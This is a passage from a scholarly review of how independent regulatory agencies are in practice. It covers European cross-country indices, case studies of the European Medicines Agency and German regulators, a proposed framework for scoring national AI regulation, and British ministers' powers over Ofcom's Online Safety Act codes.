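Governments seldom dismissed heads outright for political reasons, and far more often chose not to reappoint them when their terms ended. A fixed term therefore offers little protection to a head who wants a second one. Portugal's government chose not to reappoint Abel Mateus, the chairman of its competition authority, after he had rows with ministers over measures against former state-owned utilities.

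Hanretty and Koop also rebuilt Gilardi's index because they considered its weights arbitrary. Their statistical model is based on which provisions tend to occur together in statutes, and it gives the most weight to those that best separate strongly protected agencies from weakly protected ones. Rules on whether an agency's head may hold other public posts received a weight of 1.52, and the source of the agency's funding only 0.13. The low weight means that funding rules are only weakly related to how protective the rest of the statute is, not that money is unimportant in practice.

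They found that agencies with more legal independence also had more actual independence, after allowing for the number of veto players and the strength of the rule of law in each country. The estimated coefficient was 1.05 with a standard error of 0.34, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the effect is modest. An increase of one standard deviation in legal independence went with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence, which has a standard deviation of 0.82. For vulnerability alone, that is a drop of about four percentage points in the share of changes of government that brought a new agency head, where the average share was 9%.

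The rule of law had about twice as large an effect. Hanretty and Koop calculate that to make the Greek financial regulator as independent as its German counterpart, BaFin, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator one of the three strongest statutes in the sample.

There are reasons to treat even this modest effect with caution. The simple correlation between legal and actual independence was only 0.03, so the relationship appears only when the model includes the other factors. Including them may be legitimate. For example, Germany tends to give its regulators weak statutes, and if it leaves their heads in place anyway, a comparison that ignored legal culture would hide any benefit from stronger statutes. But the result then depends on having chosen the right factors. The effect also weakens when the window after a change of government is nine or twelve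 months instead of six, with p-values for legal independence slightly above 0.10.

### Sixteen regulators in more detail

Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) covers fewer regulators but measures independence in more detail. It studies 16 finance, competition and telecoms regulators in ten countries. Its indicators of independence from politicians include how often people move between politics and the agency, how often politicians and the agency are in contact, how much politicians influence the agency's budget and internal organisation, and whether appointments are partisan.

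Fuzzy-set analysis scores each regulator from 0 to 1 on how far it belongs to two groups, regulators independent on paper and regulators independent in practice. If formal independence were sufficient for independence in practice, no regulator would score lower in practice than on paper, and if it were necessary, none would score higher. Real data rarely fit either pattern perfectly, but Maggetti's cases depart clearly from both. BaFin and the Swedish competition authority had more independence in practice than their statutes suggest. The Swedish finance regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had much less than their strong statutes suggest.

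A formal protection can fail this test and still help on average, so the ordinary regression is also relevant. Gilardi and Maggetti report a slope of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence explains only 5% of the variation. The estimate is positive but could easily be due to chance. With 16 regulators, whose formal scores mostly lie between about 0.4 and 0.7, a modest effect would be hard to detect. Maggetti's result is therefore compatible with Hanretty and Koop's, and both suggest that a statute is a poor guide to how any particular regulator behaves. *Measuring the democratic qualities of regulatory bodies* (Policy & Politics, 2025) summarises newer research that also found large differences between regulators' scores on paper and in practice.

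Maggetti found that agencies tended to be more independent of politicians if they were older, or if they had strong statutes and operated in a political system with many veto players. Hanretty and Koop also tested agency age and found no significant effect, though they note that their data can't show how an agency changes over time.

### Party allies at the top

In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined about 700 chief executives, deputies and board members appointed to more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. The study counted appointees as government allies if they had a tie to a governing party, for example as a former minister, candidate, political aide or party member. To measure legal independence, Ennser-Jedenastik averaged the two parts of Gilardi's index that concern the agency head and the board.

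Party allies were more common among appointees at agencies with more legal protection. Government allies received 14% of appointments in the fifth with the least legal independence and 35% in the fifth with the most. The relationship remained after allowing for differences between countries, the agency's size and age, the type of post and several other factors. For an otherwise typical appointment, the predicted chance of choosing an ally rose from 3% at the bottom of the independence scale to between 26% and 28% at the top. The odds of choosing an ally were almost three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts.

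Ennser-Jedenastik's explanation is that ministers who can't control an agency's decisions have more reason to choose its leaders carefully. But a party tie doesn't prove that an appointee takes instructions or is unqualified. Some of the pattern may also come from the index, which gives a higher score when parliament takes part in appointments. If governing parties share out board seats in parliament, an agency could have both a high score and many party members on its board.

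This finding can be consistent with Hanretty and Koop's, although the two seem to conflict. A well-protected head may be a party ally when appointed and still be hard to remove after the next election. Ennser-Jedenastik cites his earlier work, in which strong legal protection helped agency heads with ties to the opposition stay in office. If so, formal independence concentrates politics in the appointment more than it removes politics from the agency, giving the minister who appoints the head more influence and later ministers less.

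### Expertise and individual devices

None of these three studies measures the expertise gap. The closest variable is Ennser-Jedenastik's count of agency staff, which made no clear difference to party appointments, but the number of staff is a weak measure of what they know. Agency age might partly reflect accumulated expertise, but it could just as well reflect reputation or habit.

Maggetti's work contains two better clues. First, regulators active in European networks, where they could draw on other regulators' expertise and information, were the most independent in practice, though this was independence from the regulated firms and not from ministers. Second, Gilardi and Maggetti describe a comparison of financial and competition regulators in the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, which found that regulators played a central part in writing the laws for their own fields. Those with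 high independence in practice had particular influence where legislators were not full-time professionals, as in Switzerland. Such legislators have few resources, so they have good reason to involve the regulator early for its information. This is consistent with a wider expertise gap shifting real authority to the agency, but Switzerland differs from the other two countries in many other ways.

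The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) lists the ability to attract, keep and motivate staff as a key determinant of whether a regulator can act independently. That is plausible, but independence may also lead to more expert staff. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials become experts because they expect to have discretion. Comparing agencies at a single point in time couldn't show whether expertise or autonomy came first.

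The studies also fail to isolate any single control device. Gilardi's index combines approval, reversal, appointment and budgets in one number. Hanretty and Koop's version has 22 items, none of which covers who may approve or overturn the agency's decisions. They dropped the questions about who appoints the head and board because the answers did not fit with the rest of the statute. Their result therefore reflects the combined effect of terms of office, dismissal rules and similar protections, and cannot show whether ministers do better with approval or with later review. Ennser-Jedenastik's average of 12 items on heads and boards has the same limitation.

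Researchers count how many regulators are subject to particular government controls. The OECD reports that the executive appoints the heads of most regulators, and that only a quarter of regulators receive a government statement of expectations. These counts don't measure what each control achieves. A better test would be for a government to change a single power at some agencies and leave the other agencies as they are.

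### A scoring framework for AI regulation

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) extend the same approach to AI policy in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They propose scoring everything a country has published on the subject, including laws, strategies, guidance and budgets. They designed the framework around China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. It has 25 criteria, which evaluators divide into narrower questions and score from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), citing the provision that supports each score.

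One question covers the oversight body's independence and authority. A body gets 3 if the law gives it some independence but its legal powers are limited or unclear. It gets 5 if it has strong statutory independence, its own rule-making power, broad powers of investigation and direct means of enforcement. Another question covers resources and expertise, where a 5 requires substantial protected long-term funding, specific high-level expertise, and plans for recruiting, keeping and training staff. Scoring expertise is an improvement on Gilardi's index and on Hanretty and Koop's, neither of which has an item for it.

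The independence question combines an agency's powers with its independence, which Hanretty and Koop treat separately. Its scale has no obvious place for a regulator that has sweeping enforcement powers but whose minister can direct how it uses them. The scale also doesn't distinguish between a minister who must approve each rule and one who can only replace the regulator's head.

The expertise score is based on statutes and plans, so a new AI regulator could earn a 5 on the day its law passes, before it has hired anyone. Even after it hires good people, the score wouldn't show whether they know more than the AI developers they oversee, or whether anyone in the minister's office can understand their work. The score would also miss a very capable technical team that isn't mentioned in any statute or plan.

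Under the default weights, independence and expertise each account for 1/120 of the total. Moving from the worst possible independence score to the best would raise a country's overall result by about 0.03 on the five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to start with the detailed scores, and they allow other weights if evaluators declare them beforehand. They state that the framework assesses policy on paper and does not estimate enforcement or outcomes, and they have not yet applied it to complete national portfolios. Given what happened with European regulators, a high score for statutory independence would be weak evidence that ministers do not interfere with an AI regulator, and might even be a reason to check who is on its board.

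### Reverse causation and anticipated obedience

The European studies all compare agencies at the same time or over the same period, which makes it hard to tell what causes what. Ennser-Jedenastik considers whether countries with heavily politicised public services write stronger statutes because nobody would otherwise believe their promises, in which case party appointments would lead to formal independence. The relationship between the two also holds among agencies within the same country, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out a minister filling one agency with allies and then giving it a strong statute to protect them from the next government. The causation in Hanretty and Koop's result could also be reversed, if governments write independence into law at agencies that already have it in practice.

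Anticipated obedience, which causes the observational equivalence problem, is harder to deal with. If an agency's head always does what the current minister wants, ministers have no reason to replace them. Turnover will be low and vulnerability zero, so this completely obedient regulator will look very independent on Hanretty and Koop's measure.

Hanretty and Koop recognise the problem but have to assume that low turnover signals independence. To defend this assumption, they examined the 26 heads who served for 12 years or more. Eighteen worked at agencies where no change of government had brought a new head, which Hanretty and Koop take as a sign that the heads were not subservient. But a head who pleased every government would have the same record. Their biographical evidence is better. Valfrid Paulsson of Sweden's environmental agency, the longest-serving head in the sample, successfully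 opposed the government's plan to dam a river. A few such cases show that long service can go with real independence, but not that it usually does. Hanretty and Koop also note that their turnover figure agrees well with Maggetti's count of early departures (a correlation of 0.67), but both measures count departures, so an obedient head who stays would look independent on either one.

This could distort the results in either direction. Heads with weak legal protection have the most reason to obey the minister. If many of them do, their agencies look more independent than they are, and the true benefit of a strong statute is larger than the estimate. But a well-protected party ally may stay for years because he or she agrees with the minister, which would make the estimate too large.

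Richer measures don't entirely solve this. Frequent contact between a minister and a regulator, one of Maggetti's indicators, could mean that the minister is giving orders or that the regulator is persuading the minister. Caughey (2019) notes that historical studies of bureaucracy often count the ability to change other people's preferences as part of autonomy. On that view, constant agreement between a minister and a regulator might be a sign of the regulator's power.

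Researchers could distinguish obedience from independence by tracking an agency's decisions across an election. If the head stays but the agency's rulings shift towards the new minister's views without new facts to explain the change, the agency was probably anticipating ministers' wishes all along. Neither Hanretty and Koop nor Ennser-Jedenastik has data on decisions.

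## Case studies of European expert agencies

Case studies show how particular decisions were made, which the cross-country indices do not. A researcher can compare the experts' advice with the final decision and see whether the person who signs it ever changes anything. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) suits this approach because it gives a scientific opinion on a medicine, but only the European Commission can authorise it.

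### From application to authorisation

The EU created this system in 1993 because the previous one had failed. Each country was supposed to recognise medicines that another had authorised, but governments regularly refused. *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control* (Gehring and Krapohl, 2007) describes the new system as compulsory for biotechnology products and for medicines against certain diseases, such as cancer and AIDS, and optional for other innovative medicines.

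A company applies directly to the agency, with a file that averages about 250,000 pages. The agency's expert committee consists mainly of people from the national medicines regulators. Two of its members, the rapporteurs, draft an opinion with help from their home regulators' staff, and the whole committee then amends and adopts it. The law allows the committee to consider only safety, efficacy and quality, with narrow exceptions for moral objections, so it can't take account of a medicine's price or the health of the drug industry.

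The Commission turns the opinion into a draft decision and sends it to a Standing Committee of member-state representatives. If no state objects within thirty days, the draft normally passes without a meeting. The Commission then issues the decision, usually within 67 days of the opinion, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*. Originally, a draft needed a qualified majority (a weighted majority of states) and otherwise went to the Council, where national ministers meet. Since a 2004 reform, blocking a draft has required a qualified majority.

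The agency formally needs two further bodies to agree with it, and they almost always did. None of the Commission's drafts up to May 2001 departed from the agency's opinion, and Gehring and Krapohl knew of no later exception when they wrote. The Standing Committee rejected none of the 262 decisions. The member states passed 253 in writing, and the other nine went to a meeting, where four won unanimous support and five a qualified majority.

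### Why the Commission usually signs

Part of the reason is that the Commission had no scientific staff of its own to check the agency's opinions. But Gehring and Krapohl argue that the rules would restrain even a well-informed Commission. It has to justify any departure from an opinion, and if it doubts the science, it must send the opinion back to the same expert committee rather than rewrite it. A company can also challenge a refusal in court, where judges will check it against the legal criteria. A government that wants to protect its own drug industry from a foreign competitor has no argument that a court would accept.

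Member states also find it awkward to attack an opinion that their own regulators helped write. Gehring and Krapohl therefore think the agency would have lost influence if the European Parliament had got the committee of independent scientists it wanted. A scientist cannot work through 250,000 pages alone, and governments would have felt less attached to the result.

Approval may still constrain the agency. Political scientists distinguish "police patrol" oversight, in which the overseer routinely checks decisions, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which the overseer waits for complaints. The EU designed its approval procedure as a police patrol, but Gehring and Krapohl argue that it works as a fire alarm. An unhappy company or an outvoted expert can alert the Commission or a government, so the committee has good reason to write opinions that are hard to attack. It adopted only 23 of its 242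 published opinions between 1995 and 2002 by majority vote, and the rest by consensus. It also limits its own freedom by publishing guidelines on how it judges evidence, and 146 of these were in force by June 2003. They aren't legally binding, but a company could cite them in court if the committee ignored them.

The member states seem to value the Standing Committee stage as a way to raise the alarm. When the Commission proposed cutting it back because it did so little, they agreed only to the change in the voting rule.

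Gehring and Krapohl conclude that this arrangement restricts the politicians more than the agency, as long as the agency's opinions are scientifically convincing. Their figures clearly show that the politicians held back. The alarm's role in keeping the opinions sound is harder to show, because careful scientists with a reputation to protect might have written the same opinions without it.

Court review is also easier for some people to obtain than for others. A company can readily sue over a refusal, but patients and doctors rarely have the right to challenge an approval. In 2003 an EU court refused to hear a challenge from an employee who had been responsible for testing a medicine, because the approval did not affect her directly and individually. A government can always sue, but may choose not to. The agency therefore faces more legal risk when it wrongly rejects a medicine than when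 it wrongly approves one.

### When the Commission held back

The Commission eventually overrode a favourable opinion on Orphacol, which treats rare liver disorders that can be fatal in the first weeks or months of life if untreated. The agency's committee recommended authorising it in December 2010 and again in April 2011, but the Commission drafted a refusal. The Standing Committee and then an appeal committee voted against the draft, but the Commission still refused the authorisation in May 2012. The manufacturer sued, and the General Court of the European Union annulled the refusal (*The General Court annuls the Commission's decision*, 2013). Agence Europe's *CTRS intends to pursue Commission over Orphacol* reported in September 2013 that the Commission had granted the authorisation, almost three years after the first favourable opinion.

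This dispute was mainly legal. The manufacturer had submitted published literature instead of its own trials, under an exception for substances with at least ten years of well-established medical use. The Commission denied that the substance's use in French hospitals since 1993 qualified. It did not challenge the experts' view that a controlled trial would be unethical because it would expose patients to severe liver damage or death.

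Translarna, a medicine for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is a less clear case. In September 2023 the committee recommended that the Commission not renew Translarna's authorisation, and it confirmed this in January 2024. In May 2024, according to EMA, the Commission asked the committee whether the data were comprehensive enough for a conclusion and whether additional evidence from patients in ordinary care might change that conclusion. Citeline's *European Commission Dangles Conditional Approval Reprieve For PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna* called this "a very rare move" and attributed it to scientific questions from member-state experts and a recent court ruling on impartiality.

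That ruling concerned Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependency. According to Investigate Europe, two of the experts who worked on its application were employees of a rival company. The agency had called them in for an ad hoc committee although it already had a psychiatry committee, and the court said the agency should "systematically consult" its scientific advisory groups.

EMA's *Translarna* notice states that a further re-examination again failed to confirm that the medicine worked. The agency repeated its advice not to renew the authorisation in June and October 2024 and in March 2025, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna ataluren*, and the Commission finally followed it. The Commission's power delayed the result by more than a year but did not change it.

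No complete count of departures seems to exist for the years since Gehring and Krapohl wrote. The known cases fit their fire alarm account quite well, since a court ruling and outside experts prompted the Commission to act on Translarna. The cases also suggest that the Commission is most willing to disagree on questions its lawyers can judge.

The Commission can also lose in court when it follows its experts. In 2000 it withdrew the authorisations of a group of older slimming drugs after the expert committee changed its mind about them. The manufacturers sued, and the court ruled against the Commission because the committee had reassessed the drugs without any new scientific findings. Gehring and Krapohl note that the judges examined the scientific opinion in great detail, far beyond the procedural review one might expect from a court.

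### Expertise against the Commission and against industry

The medicines agency might be unusual. In *Driven by Expertise and Insulation?*, Ossege (2015) compared it with the European Food Safety Authority and the European Chemicals Agency, which also give scientific opinions that the Commission and member states base decisions on. He conducted 39 interviews with agency staff, committee members and outsiders, including people from the Commission, industry federations and campaign groups. He coded the interviewees' statements as showing high, medium or low autonomy, and compared them with annual reports and external evaluations.

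In this study, Ossege uses "autonomy" to mean an agency's freedom to form its own opinion and "influence" to mean whether anyone follows that opinion. The distinction matters for the food authority, which other researchers have rated as less autonomous than the medicines agency. Ossege found similarly high autonomy at all three agencies but notes that policymakers may disregard the food authority's opinions. Low influence might even protect autonomy, since lobbyists have less reason to pressure an agency whose advice doesn't decide much.

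All but one of the interviewees considered the agencies' scientific work free from outside influence. The exception thought industry had influenced the food authority's treatment of genetically modified organisms. Two others worried that the chemicals agency was too close to industry, though one of them admitted having no proof.

The agencies' expertise protected them well against the Commission. Commission representatives attended committee meetings as observers but seldom spoke. One interviewee from the medicines agency said that Commission staff sometimes did not understand an opinion and came back with questions. Responsibility for that agency moved from the Commission's industry department to its health department in 2010, and oversight then increased, but the Commission's extra influence seems to have been limited to legal matters.

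Expertise was less useful against companies, which often know more than the agencies because they develop the products, run the tests and supply the data. The agencies rarely do experiments themselves. Still, they knew enough to find flaws in applications, and some interviewees described deliberate attempts to hide things. Companies withdrew about 14.5% of the initial applications submitted to the medicines agency between 2009 and 2011 before its committee gave a final opinion, and another 5.5% received a negative opinion. Companies probably withdrew some of these applications for commercial reasons, but the withdrawals suggest that much of the agency's power never appears in its published opinions.

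The agencies' stronger defence against industry was their power to write and interpret procedural rules, which Ossege calls "procedural insulation". An agency can demand new kinds of test data or tighten its conflict-of-interest rules. Such changes usually improve its work, but they also leave outsiders with fewer ways to influence it. In politically sensitive cases the agencies used the rules more strategically. An interviewee at the medicines agency described taking extra care over the wording of conclusions and following the procedure exactly.

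This defence has drawbacks. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest made it harder for the medicines and food agencies to recruit experts, because many leading scientists have worked with industry. Small companies and campaign groups struggled with the complex procedures. The food authority once made a legally consistent but not obviously sensible decision to reject the claim that water prevents dehydration. It did so because the applicant had offered water loss in tissues as a risk factor, and the authority considered it a measure of the condition itself.

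The chemicals agency's procedures also failed to prevent delay. Its risk committee first put gallium arsenide, a material used in microelectronics, in a mild hazard category, then moved it to the most severe category for carcinogens after a public consultation produced new evidence. Companies complained that they would have responded differently to the consultation if they had known such a strict result was possible. The Commission feared a lawsuit and asked the agency to look again. The committee then moved the substance down one step, to a category with similar consequences for industry. A committee member admitted that this "sounds like a rotten compromise" but maintained that only science had influenced it. The final decision was still pending when Ossege wrote, because industry had submitted more information. The committee member thought some companies kept reopening decisions deliberately,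 as a strategy.

Ossege's evidence is good on how the agencies work day to day but weaker on how independent they are. Agency scientists have an interest in describing themselves as independent, and a scientist who has gradually learned what the Commission will accept might sincerely report no pressure. Ossege also chose highly technical agencies because expertise was most likely to matter there, and warns that it may give less technical agencies weaker protection.

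### German ministries and the power to instruct

The Commission can refuse an opinion or send it back, but it can't tell the medicines agency what to conclude. German ministries often have more power over their agencies. German administrative law distinguishes legal supervision (*Rechtsaufsicht*), which covers only whether an agency acted lawfully, from functional supervision (*Fachaufsicht*), which also covers whether the agency made the right decision and lets the ministry instruct it to decide differently.

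If the hypothetical Dam Safety Office were a German agency, legal supervision would let the ministry check whether the Office had the power to attach conditions to a licence and whether it had heard the residents' objections. Functional supervision would also let the ministry order a limit of three metres instead of two. The ministry's lawyers could make the legal checks without knowing much about dams, but judging the limit requires engineers. A wide expertise gap therefore weakens functional supervision much more than legal supervision, even though functional supervision gives the ministry more formal power.

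*The consequences of delegation to independent agencies* (Gehring, 2004) describes how the German government gave up much of this power over telecommunications. Until 1989 a single state authority ran and supervised the telephone network. From 1995 special chambers inside the ministry settled disputes between telephone companies, but the ministry could give them binding orders and revise their decisions. In 1998 the chambers became the core of a separate agency. The economics ministry could still issue general directives, which it had to publish in the official gazette, but it could no longer make or change individual decisions.

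The ministry kept the power to appoint the head of the agency and the members of its chambers, and to replace them at any time. Gehring regards these powers and the directives as an emergency brake. Using them to punish an unwelcome decision would be highly visible and would damage the arrangement the government had set up to attract investors.

Gehring argues that the government accepted these limits to make a credible commitment not to favour Deutsche Telekom, the former monopoly. The state still owned a large share of the company, so ministers who set its prices would have been tempted to help it at the expense of competitors. The expertise gap does not explain the government's decision, because most of the agency's staff came from the old ministry, which had enough technical knowledge to regulate the market and could easily have acquired the economic knowledge.

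In Gehring's account, control works mainly through general rules made in advance and through courts afterwards. The rules still left the agency a lot to decide. For example, the law required Telekom's charges for connecting other networks to reflect the costs of "efficient provision of services", but did not specify which costs counted. Telekom wanted to include its investments in East Germany and the pensions of its former civil servants. The original charge was instead the midpoint between the average for ten comparable countries and the level in the three cheapest, a method that was not in the law.

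Gehring argues that the prospect of a court case makes the agency listen to all sides and give good reasons. He doesn't compare the quality of its decisions before and after 1998, so this is more of a theoretical argument than a finding. Thatcher (2002) reports in *Regulation after delegation* that companies challenged about 80% of the agency's decisions in court, with roughly 2,000 cases between 1998 and 2002.

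### What ministers did with their powers

Thatcher's study covers competition, utility, media and financial regulatory agencies in Britain, France, Germany and Italy, mostly between 1990 and 2001. No government in the sample formally dismissed a regulator. Between 13% and 17% of regulators resigned before their terms ended, often for personal or professional reasons. Ministers used appointments more politically in some countries than in others. None of the 33 British regulators had a publicly known party affiliation, compared with 30 of the 41 Italians.

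Thatcher found little public data on how often ministers overturned decisions, but the available figures are low. Germany's economics ministers overruled the Federal Cartel Office on mergers only six times between 1973 and 2000, and not at all after 1989. The Cartel Office refused 37 mergers between 1990 and 2000, so ministers had some opportunities to overrule it.

German law lets the minister override the Cartel Office and approve a merger if its wider economic benefits or the public interest outweigh the harm to competition. The Cartel Office can't consider these grounds, so the minister doesn't need to know more about markets than it does to use the power. The low number of overrides is therefore hard to attribute to ministers' ignorance of markets.

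In Britain, the trade and industry secretary decided whether to send a merger to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission for a full investigation, after a recommendation from the Office of Fair Trading. The secretary rejected 14 of these recommendations between 1990 and 1997, and Thatcher found four rejections of the Commission's own reports. Thatcher calls such rejections extremely rare, and they were rare relative to the 2,490 mergers that qualified for review between 1990 and 2000. But most mergers are uncontroversial, and only 115 went to a full investigation, so ministers may have intervened fairly often in the controversial cases.

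A count of overrides also leaves out the decisions that never reach the regulator. In France the minister chose whether to consult the competition council about a merger, and consulted it in 78 of 6,453 cases. A minister who expects unwelcome advice can avoid asking for it, which leaves nothing to override. The European Commission can't do this with medicines, because companies apply directly to the agency. Gehring and Krapohl consider this an important source of the agency's strength.

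Thatcher leaves open whether ministers controlled the regulators, but suggests that any control came through money or informal contact. Regulators in these countries were often small. France's competition council had 110 staff and a budget of 1.9 million euros in 2000, while Britain's two competition bodies had 547 staff and the equivalent of 68.6 million euros. Earlier studies had found regular contact between ministers and Oftel, Britain's telecoms regulator, but disagreed about whether Oftel was independent.

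### Why overrides are rare

Overrides may be rare because ministers defer to experts who know more, because ministers and the agency want the same thing, or because the agency adjusts its decisions in advance to suit ministers. The cases suggest that ministers may also understand the issue and disagree with the agency, but think the drawbacks of intervening outweigh the benefits.

Deference to expertise fits the Commission's treatment of most medicines, but not German telecommunications, where the ministry gave up its power over individual decisions even though it understood the field.

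Agreement cannot explain everything either. Gehring and Krapohl point out that the same governments had regularly refused to recognise each other's authorisations of medicines. Some of those refusals may have reflected distrust of foreign regulators more than different aims, but the split votes on the agency's committee are stronger evidence of disagreement. Experts were outvoted on 23 opinions, yet member states failed to reach unanimity on only five decisions. The two counts cover slightly different periods, but most governments seem to have accepted an opinion even after their own expert had voted against it.

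The evidence on whether agencies give way in advance is mixed. The medicines agency stood by its opinions on Orphacol and Translarna after the Commission had shown its doubts. The German telecoms agency repeatedly refused prices that the partly state-owned Telekom wanted to charge, although the government also wanted more competition. The chemicals agency did shift its position slightly on gallium arsenide. But these open disagreements are a biased sample, because an agency that gives way early leaves no disagreement to study. Ossege's interviews suggest a milder form of anticipation, in which agencies worry about lawsuits and put more effort into wording and procedure without changing their conclusions. This resembles Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, in which an agency does more of the work its overseer can see.

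The deterrents to overriding an agency are probably underrated. A German minister has to publish a directive, and the Commission has to give reasons that a court can test. In *Market Reform and Controversial Regulatory Administration*, Christensen, Sitter and Sørensen (2005) give a British example of how publicity strengthens the deterrent. As finance minister, Kenneth Clarke began publishing the minutes of his meetings with the Bank of England, so voters could see when he had rejected the Bank's advice and blame him if he was wrong. Christensen and colleagues also argue that politicians may make regulators independent partly to obscure who is responsible for risky decisions. A minister with that motive would lose this benefit by intervening.

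These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

| Why overrides are rare | The overseer hires its own experts | A new overseer has different aims | Overriding becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to experts | More overrides | Little change | Little change |
| Agreement on aims | Little change | More overrides | Little change |
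| The agency gives way in advance | Opinions move closer to the overseer's wishes | Opinions shift towards the new aims | Opinions move closer to the overseer's wishes |
| Overriding costs too much | Little change | More overrides only where the stakes are high | More overrides |

Two changes in the medicines agency's history could be used to test these predictions. The 2004 reform made it harder for a minority of governments to hold up a draft. If the expert committee had been adjusting its opinions to avoid trouble with such minorities, it should have become more willing to outvote their experts afterwards. In 2010, oversight of the agency moved from the Commission's industry department to its health department, which probably had somewhat different priorities. If the committee followed the Commission's wishes, it might then have become stricter about safety. Ossege's interviewees noticed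 only more legal scrutiny, but comparing the committee's opinions on similar medicines before and after the move would provide better evidence than their impressions.

Researchers would also need the rapporteurs' first drafts, to see whether opinions changed after contact with the Commission, and the files on withdrawn applications. In Ossege's figures, about one application in seven was withdrawn, so a study of final opinions alone would miss many cases in which somebody conceded.

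## British ministers' legal powers and how they have been used

British law often requires ministers to publish the orders they give to regulators, so readers can compare ministers' legal powers with how they have used them. This comparison leaves out private conversations, which nobody has to publish. The minister is usually a Secretary of State, the head of a government department.

### One code from draft to force

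The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search engines, and services where users share content, to protect people in Britain from illegal material. They must also protect children from some material that is legal but harmful. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and writes codes of practice that recommend ways to comply. The codes are not compulsory, but a company that takes the recommended measures counts as having met the corresponding legal duty.

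In 2026 Ofcom amended its codes to deal with intimate images shared without consent. The amendment recommends hash matching, in which software creates a digital identifier for a known abusive image and uses it to find later copies. The dates below come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *Explanatory memorandum* (2026); *Online Safety Act* (2026), the notice DSIT published with the draft; and Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026).

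| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ofcom consults on a package of new measures, including hash matching |
| February 2026 | The Prime Minister publicly promises rapid action on intimate image abuse, and Ofcom then decides to fast-track this measure |
| 15 May 2026 | Ofcom submits the draft to the Secretary of State |
| 18 May 2026 | Ofcom publishes its reasons |
| 1 June 2026 | The Secretary of State lays the draft before Parliament without directing any change |
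| 30 September 2026 | The measure takes effect |

About 50 organisations and individuals commented on hash matching. Some worried that databases of unverified hashes, where nobody has checked that the original image was abusive, could lead services to flag innocent pictures. Ofcom answered the comments in its statement of reasons and drafted guidance on how much of the flagged content people should review. The minister had 17 days between receiving the draft and laying it before Parliament, and would have had to understand error rates in image databases to improve on Ofcom's answer.

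Under the Act, the Secretary of State must either lay a draft code for regulated user-to-user and search services before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable or direct Ofcom to modify it, and so cannot simply refuse it. A direction needs a specific ground, which can be an international obligation or "exceptional reasons" relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. For codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse, reasons of national security or public safety do not have to be exceptional.

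A direction cannot require Ofcom to recommend a particular measure. The minister normally has to publish the direction with reasons, and must tell Parliament that it exists even when its contents are secret. Ofcom has to comply and explain how it changed the draft, and the minister can then issue another direction on the same grounds.

If the minister has given no direction, the code goes ahead unless either House of Parliament rejects it within 40 days. After most directions, both Houses have to vote in favour, so a minister who intervenes has to defend the change in two votes. The main exception is for security and public safety changes to the terrorism and child abuse codes.

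Parliament can veto an Ofcom code but cannot amend it, which makes it hard for members to get a stronger one. Westminster Brief's *Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2025) records a House of Lords debate on codes that had come into effect in July 2025. Lord Clement-Jones complained that they did little about design features such as endless scrolling. In May he had tabled a motion of regret, which expresses disapproval without blocking anything, but the House did not debate it until 30 October. Another peer agreed that the codes lacked ambition but did not want to delay their implementation. As in the dam example, a veto can leave people less protected, because rejecting a weak code leaves children with no code until Ofcom writes another.

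### Influence without a direction

The government did not use its power of direction on any of the four sets of drafts it laid between December 2024 and June 2026. DSIT's *Online Safety Act* (2024) states that the Secretary of State had considered the drafts of the first codes on illegal content and did not intend to give a direction. DSIT's *Online Safety Act* (2025) includes the same statement for the children's codes, and so do the memoranda for the two later sets, the hash-matching amendment and a group of crisis measures laid later in June 2026.

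This is weaker evidence of deference to experts than it might seem, because Parliament had made the power narrow. Earlier versions of the bill let ministers direct Ofcom for reasons of "public policy", which could cover almost anything. Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, argued that if Ofcom had based a draft code on evidence, a minister who changed it for public policy reasons would look irrational, and companies could challenge the code in court. It added that ministers had no equivalent powers over broadcasting. *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill* (Woods, Perrin and Walsh, 2023) objected to ministers intruding on decisions about speech. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords question ‘extensive’ government online safety powers*, the digital minister Paul Scully replied that the bill would include safeguards against undue interference.

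The final Act does not include public policy as a ground for a direction, so a minister who merely thought a code was too expensive for small companies, or too weak, would have no obvious legal basis for issuing one.

Ministers can also make their views known earlier, because Ofcom must consult the Secretary of State, among others, while it prepares a draft. The consultation rules don't require either side to publish what the minister asked for. If Ofcom changed the draft at that stage, the later record would show that the minister accepted it unchanged.

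The two amendments of June 2026 partly show this influence. Ofcom had proposed hash matching eight months before the Prime Minister's promise, so the promise seems to have changed only the timetable. The influence on the crisis measures is harder to judge. After riots in the summer of 2024, Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State, wrote to Ofcom (*Tackling illegal content online and implementation of the Online Safety Act*) to ask whether it was considering targeted measures for the next version of its code. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that high-risk services prepare a crisis protocol and open a dedicated channel for the police. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) attributes the decision to fast-track these measures to interest from the government, Parliament and others. Ofcom may have proposed them because of the letter or because of the riots themselves.

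A letter is more flexible than a direction in that a minister can use it to ask for a particular measure, but Ofcom may decline the request.

The expert view has prevailed at least once even where the minister had the final decision. The Act puts extra duties on certain large services, and the Secretary of State sets the thresholds after advice from Ofcom. Critics wanted the top category to include small but risky sites. Kyle (2024) adopted Ofcom's recommendation, which limits the category to services that recommend content to users and have more than 34 million monthly British users, or more than 7 million if users can also share other people's posts. He said that thresholds should rest on evidence and on the factors listed in the Act, and that his priority was to implement the duties quickly. His concern for speed resembles Aghion and Tirole's point about urgency, since further research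 would have delayed the duties he wanted to enforce.

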